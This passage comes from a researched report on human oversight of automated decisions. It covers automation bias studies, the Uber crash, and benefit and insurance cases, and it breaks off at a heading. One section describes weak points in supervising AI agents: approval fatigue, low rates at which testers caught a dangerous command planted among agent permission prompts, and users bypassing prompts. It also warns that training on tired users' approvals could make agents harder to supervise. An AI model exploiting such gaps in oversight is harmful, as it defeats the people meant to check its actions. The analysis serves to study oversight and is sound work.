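| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
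| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car didn't warn her until a fifth of a second before the impact, so she had to notice the danger herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

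She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. That was on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, and nothing had happened. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

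About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. To avoid possible radar interference, it had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings, which would have shown an operator using a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that the word "complacency" attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind. He argues that 72 routine runs of the route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

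One crash isn't enough to tell how much was complacency and how much was misconduct. Mackworth's observers failed at a task they were trying to do, whereas this operator had chosen to watch something else. Still, Uber's safety plan relied on operators staying ready for rare emergencies, and Uber didn't check whether they were ready.

### AI agents and approval fatigue

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages, and each step can go wrong. A reviewer of the city's current model judges one flag per claim. If the city instead used an agent to collect payslips, write to employers and draft letters, and it took 12 actions for each of the 1,000 flagged claims, caseworkers who approved every action would receive 12,000 requests a month.

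Software developers already work this way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. These permission prompts keep a human in the loop, but they also cause approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They evidently do object when they have a whole plan to judge, although many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than safety.

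Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

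This resembles the decline Mackworth found, but over successive prompts rather than minutes. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so readers can't calculate their d′. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands the company describes as clearly dangerous.

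If one in 500 of the city's 12,000 requests a month were harmful, for example because the agent was about to send a claimant's file to the wrong employer, caseworkers would receive 24 harmful requests a month. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about three of them.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

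Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions from start to finish. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this share rises to more than 40% for users with 750 or more sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions beforehand and step in more often during the work, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

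That could be a sensible use of attention or a way to avoid a tedious task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, interprets the gradual change as growing trust but acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste. The interruption rate doesn't settle the question either, because a user may interrupt to add a requirement rather than to stop a mistake.

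In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval prompts for most individual and team subscribers with an automated check that blocks risky actions. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

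Banks that use agents face the same problem with documents. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. That gives a bank a strong incentive to shorten the check. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals that the article cites, 34% chose reviewers' deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their safety measures, making it the most common answer. The survey didn't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

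### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities they need to do it. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. A user who is also trying to get a job done starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Because the user does less of the work, they understand it less well and find the next error harder to spot.

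They also fear a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next version harder to supervise. This is plausible, but they have not shown that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and developers' accounts of losing concentration.

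I find that evidence thin, because writing an essay is different from supervising an agent and developers' accounts can't show how common the problem is. Anthropic's testers provide better evidence, since their catch rate fell within a single session, but that drop shows fatigue, from which people may recover overnight. To show that oversight wears people down over months, researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly, including on work without AI.

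Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations, logs and interfaces will solve the problem, but they point out that people need attention to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or make users trust the system too much. Better interfaces also don't shorten a caseworker's shift. Still, the difference between 39% of plans rejected and 3% of prompts rejected suggests that what people are asked to review matters a great deal.

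The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that current laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that developers who rely on users' ratings to improve their systems need those users to keep paying attention.

Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems, although its own testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

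## How people judge an AI recommendation

A caseworker can read every payslip in a flagged claim and still approve a wrong flag, because knowing that the model flagged the claim can change how they read the payslips. Researchers usually study this by giving people incorrect advice and counting how many follow it.

### Automation bias and related tendencies

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves a flag although the payslips are in order. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a caseworker checking a sample of passed claims misses a forged payslip because the model had passed the claim.

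The idea comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think through all they have.

It can be sensible to rely on a system that is usually right, so following a wrong recommendation isn't always a sign of bias. The EU AI Act describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider a simplified version of the psychological concept. To show that people rely on a system too much, researchers need a comparison, such as the same people's decisions without advice or their response to the same advice from a human.

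Several other tendencies can look like automation bias in the city's records.

| Tendency | Example | Difference from automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A caseworker puts an overpayment at €900 because the first figure they saw was €1,000 | Any starting figure can have this effect, including a colleague's |
| Automation complacency | A caseworker stops opening payslips because the model has been reliable | The caseworker doesn't check, whereas automation bias can also affect someone who does |
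| Confirmation bias | A caseworker notices only the documents that fit a suspicion | The suspicion can be the caseworker's own |
| Algorithm aversion | A caseworker rejects correct flags after seeing the model make a silly mistake | The caseworker gives the output too little weight |

Automation bias is hard to separate from complacency because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, researchers often understand the bias as a lack or misplacement of attention. People can also go from trusting an algorithm too much to trusting it too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall.

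### Harsh and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether experts correct a mistake less often when they think an AI made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

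The researchers also varied whether the mistake was harsh or lenient. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. A list beside the exercise showed teachers which answers were right. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

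| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The remaining error in the harsh version was 22% larger when teachers thought the mark came from an AI, after adjusting for teachers' age, education, location and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference was about 14%.

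For lenient marks, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and colleague labels, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. When they analysed harsh and lenient marks together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between the two. The label's effect therefore probably depends on whether the marks are harsh or lenient, but these results don't establish that teachers treat lenient marks from an AI and from a colleague alike.

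The label also accounted for a fairly small part of the error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the suggested mark, which was three points off, their own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one. Anchoring could explain much of this, but no group of teachers marked the work without a suggestion. Some may have believed that a student with one right answer out of five deserved more than a 2.

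Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%, which add up to more than 100% because each was estimated separately. The explanation is shaky because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after marking, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions.

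A wrong flag resembles a harsh mark because both are mistakes that harm one person. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will leave a wrong flag uncorrected slightly more often when it comes from the model than from a colleague.

### Errors that take effort or knowledge to correct

To study the task itself, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand so they could choose which were wrong and how. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

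The kind of error made a great difference:

- Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped or invented number.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions they had been given.

In one table the AI's figure was right, but participants needed specialist knowledge to see why. Only 21% judged it correctly.

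These results suggest that caseworkers would easily spot a wrong date of birth but have more trouble noticing when a flag is based on a misapplied rule about irregular income. A single catch rate for both kinds of error would not show that difference.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than those who only had to click "incorrect", and accepted more wrong ones. The abstract of the version published in 2026, *Bias in the Loop*, presents this as a drawback of adding effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66%. The extra work did make people more reluctant to object, and in the city that reluctance would still leave more claimants under needless investigation.

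A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three tables were all correct or all wrong. The second result doesn't fit the idea that an early mistake puts people off an algorithm, although three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind.

People's attitudes mattered more. Among participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, AI sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts. This evidence does not justify recruiting sceptics as caseworkers, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to object. Where only 30% of flags are wrong, as in the city, more of a sceptic's objections would fall on correct flags.

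### Does experience protect people?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

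| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

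The table doesn't include how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap may be help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. The AI gave a false finding on some scans that had no aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans entirely unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

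Experience reduced the bias in both studies and apparently eliminated it in the aneurysm study. But an unchanged count is weak evidence that experts are immune when each group has only 30 readings. The two tasks also differ, since an expert may have less room for doubt when deciding whether there is an aneurysm than when choosing among several categories of suspicion.

The results for Greek teachers seem to contradict this. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but no significant effect on those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or were less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. They found that the effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

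Separating knowledge of the task from familiarity with technology makes the results easier to reconcile. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can form an independent opinion of the next one. A teacher who is good with computers doesn't necessarily mark better, and may expect more of the software. By the same reasoning, the city should prefer caseworkers who know benefit law to those who are comfortable with AI.

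### Doctors and faulty advice from language models

A language model's output can include arguments for its answer, unlike a marker on a scan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

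Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, it was about 28 points on the three cases with faulty ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

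The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI recommendations made their decisions less accurate than they were without AI.

#### Citations and explanations

An overseer might resist bad advice if the system had to give reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering a question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

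Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the effect of the sources depended on whether CORA was right:

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

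Doctors looked for support, as careful readers should, and were good at rejecting wrong answers that had none. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source appeared to back it. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random, so wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with.

Other studies of explanations are also discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

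A reason for an AI recommendation is useful to an overseer only if they can check it against something else. If a system flags a claim with the note "income changed three times", the caseworker can check the payslips and may find that the claimant works irregular shifts. If the caseworker reads only the note, it just makes the flag more convincing.

Checking an AI's answers can also mislead people. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers assess a language model's answers to questions on law, surgery and an invented language. After doing their own research online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. They had seen each answer before they began their research, and may have looked for support rather than for reasons to doubt it.

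### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

The EU AI Act relies on human overseers partly to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers do this. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

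The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

One group chose without AI advice. A second group got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. A third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

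Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and participants could override the fair AI to suit those preferences.

According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants choosing between two applicants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Random choices would match the advice about half the time, so participants were far from following it blindly. Still, the AI's modest influence was enough to shift choices towards the applicants it favoured.

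Participants knew about the bias and could see it on the screen, so lack of information can't explain the result. Their priorities may explain some of it. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in the interviews. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations need to address human and machine bias together.

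The city therefore can't rely on a caseworker's review to correct for a model that wrongly flags migrants more often. A caseworker who is suspicious of migrants may approve those flags, and one with a different prejudice may add a new bias.

### When people and AI do worse than the better of the two

People who work with an AI system may do better than they would alone but still worse than the system alone. In the largest synthesis on this question, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Recchia and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

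Combinations of people and AI usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to show losses on tasks where people had to decide something and gains on tasks where they created something, such as a text. Reviewing the city's flags is a decision task, while drafting letters to claimants with AI would be a creative one.

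A hypothetical example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, helps to explain the losses. A diagnostic tool is right for 90% of patients and doctors are right for 80%. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 patients:

- both are right about 72
- only the tool is right about 18
- only the doctor is right about 8
- both are wrong about 2

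A doctor who always follows the tool gets 90 cases right. The doctor can beat that only by overruling the tool, which would help 8 patients and harm 18. A doctor who overrules the tool in a random half of their disagreements corrects 4 of its errors but rejects 9 of its correct answers, and so gets 85 cases right. That is better than the 80 the doctor gets right alone but worse than the tool's 90.

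People who are better than the AI at a task have more correct opinions to keep, and they are presumably better at recognising bad advice. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people in an earlier experiment may have done well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This works as long as people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, but it doesn't help them find the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer.

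The CORA study shows the same pattern in real answers. Its published counts are enough to calculate how CORA alone would have done on the same 736 decisions.

| Who decides | Right answers, of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge choosing between doctor and CORA | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors gained a lot from CORA but would have gained more by accepting every answer it gave. If they had always chosen the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have got 84 more right. In 61 of those cases, the doctor was wrong and did not adopt CORA's correct answer. In 17, the doctor gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. In the other six, the doctor dropped a right answer that matched CORA's. So these doctors lost far more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad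 advice, although the paper's title refers to the second danger.

This finding helps balance a literature that concentrates on automation bias. If the city trained its caseworkers only to distrust the model, it could increase this larger loss.

Later evidence is more mixed but does not overturn the earlier findings. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI. The combinations may have improved, or there may have been too few studies to detect a loss. *AI Consilium* reports that, in systematic reviews from 2026, clinicians using language models outperformed clinicians alone on average on several measures of diagnosis. The gains varied widely, and the reviews found substantial risks of bias in the studies and of publication bias.

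Those reviews don't contradict the meta-analysis, because they compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones rather than with the better of doctor and machine. The same trial can look different under the two comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In a later trial on how to treat patients, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores, but again they didn't clearly outperform the model.

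As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and human involvement in those tasks tends to lower accuracy. This is a reason not to override the AI routinely, but oversight may still be worthwhile, since a city may accept more errors overall in order to harm fewer innocent claimants.

### Experiments and daily work

People may catch more or fewer AI errors at work than they did in the experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, the same share as among the city's flags but probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying their figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so radiologists might catch a smaller share at work. But they may also look harder when a patient's treatment depends on their answers,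 which it didn't in the experiment.

The Greek teachers had an unusually easy task because the list told them which answers were right. Goulas and colleagues point out that real marking involves ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make teachers rely more on the AI or judge more independently. Beck and colleagues' participants were online workers with no stake in the emissions data. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between typing errors and conceptual ones, therefore probably transfer to other settings better than the catch rates do.

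Evidence from patient care is scarcer and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians still did much better than the radiologists who were given wrong suggestions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help, and did hardly better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but doctors who agreed with a sound assessment would write much the same notes as doctors who had never seen it. To learn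 how doctors respond to a wrong assessment, researchers would have to identify the consultations in which the chatbot was mistaken.

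## Overriding a system at work: time, authority and incentives

A caseworker who concludes that a flag is wrong may have to write a justification, persuade a supervisor or miss a target in order to reject it. Few experiments include any of these obstacles. Records from job centres, an insurer, a benefits agency, a child-welfare hotline and the courts provide better evidence.

### Poland's job centres

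In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software scored 24 items, eight from the person's file and 16 from an interview with a counsellor. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which shut them out of nearly all the regular programmes. They had no procedure for appealing against a profile, so a correction depended largely on the counsellor.

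Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of them had done it at least once, so many knew the option existed. They could accept a profile without explanation, but they had to type a justification to change one, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also warned them that it recorded every change.

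They had little time to think about it either. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas attributes the rarity of changes mainly to this lack of time, but adds that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

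Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the 0.58% can't be used to work out what share of errors counsellors caught. But counsellors seem unlikely to have agreed with the software more than 99% of the time. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

The figure also leaves out changes that counsellors made less openly, by choosing how to record the answers that determined the score. The software's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor sometimes recorded it as "too much competition". Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. A counsellor who steered the answers could change the result, to the person's benefit or harm, without writing a justification or leaving an override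 in the log.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have decided alone what data the system used, and the government then agreed to abolish profiling by December 2019. Counsellors had by then been able to reject the system's results for more than four years.

### Cigna's bulk denials

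The US health insurer Cigna used a much simpler system, which checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. Such a list of rules would probably not count as AI under the EU AI Act, but the doctors' role was much like that of the city's caseworkers. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

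ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

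Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described the system as a way to speed up payment for certain routine screenings but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The cost of a proper review may explain why one was unlikely. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Having a doctor read each file would have cost more than the denial saved. The doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

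Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again. One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. ProPublica did not have an error rate for the other denials, and this one case is not enough to estimate it.

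### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency has published error rates for fraud decisions made with and without human involvement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer program to identify fraud and impose penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined the fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

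| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(A higher figure, 93%, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported on an earlier check of only some of the cases.)

The agency didn't assign cases at random, so the difference of 41 percentage points is weaker evidence for human review than it seems. The cases it referred to investigators may have been more likely to involve fraud. The table also covers only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out every case in which an investigator cleared the claimant.

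This makes the investigators' catch rate impossible to calculate, because the published figures are consistent with both a high rate and a rate of zero. If 85% of the suspicions in the referred cases were wrong at the start, as in the other cases, investigators who never cleared a guilty claimant would have had to catch about 86% of the wrong ones to bring the share down to 44%. If 44% were wrong from the start, the investigators may have caught none.

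Investigators failed to catch about 9,900 wrong fraud findings. An interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the main reason. In 72% of the reversed cases that involved staff, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter.

A worker might earn $6,000 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and then claim benefits. The agency's method averaged those wages over all 13 weeks, to about $460 a week, so the claimant would appear to have been working while claiming to have no income. An investigator who followed this method would reach the same conclusion as the computer, however carefully they read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

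An investigator could have caught some of the other mistakes. In 15% of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, which the original staff might also have learned by asking.

The agency said that in most of the cases where it reversed a fraud finding, the claimant had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to claimants because a fraud finding carried a penalty. By August 2017, two years after it had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

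### Allegheny County's hotline

Human review worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled as "mandatory" investigations the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating one.

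A technical fault then created a natural test. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated certain scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers chose to investigate 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat fewer than 34% of the correct ones, which is a real but fairly small difference.

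They did much better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have been marked mandatory were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen. The investigators' findings supported these choices. In the same band, more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

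The workers had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, in which a neighbour or teacher might describe an injury or a child left alone, and they could open the county's records themselves. If the faulty query returned no previous reports for a family, a worker could look the family up and find three. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. New recruits might not, and Bainbridge had the same worry about new operators of automated plants.

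The display showed only a score, with no reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped workers notice the fault, but might also have persuaded them they didn't need to check the original records.

In this study, a "mistaken" score is a displayed score that differed from the one the model should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child, and a worker could have good reasons to reject a correct one, for example because the county had recently investigated the same family. So the 34% doesn't show how often workers were wrong to override a score. But the workers were making real decisions about real children, an advantage over most laboratory experiments.

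### Judges who override risk scores

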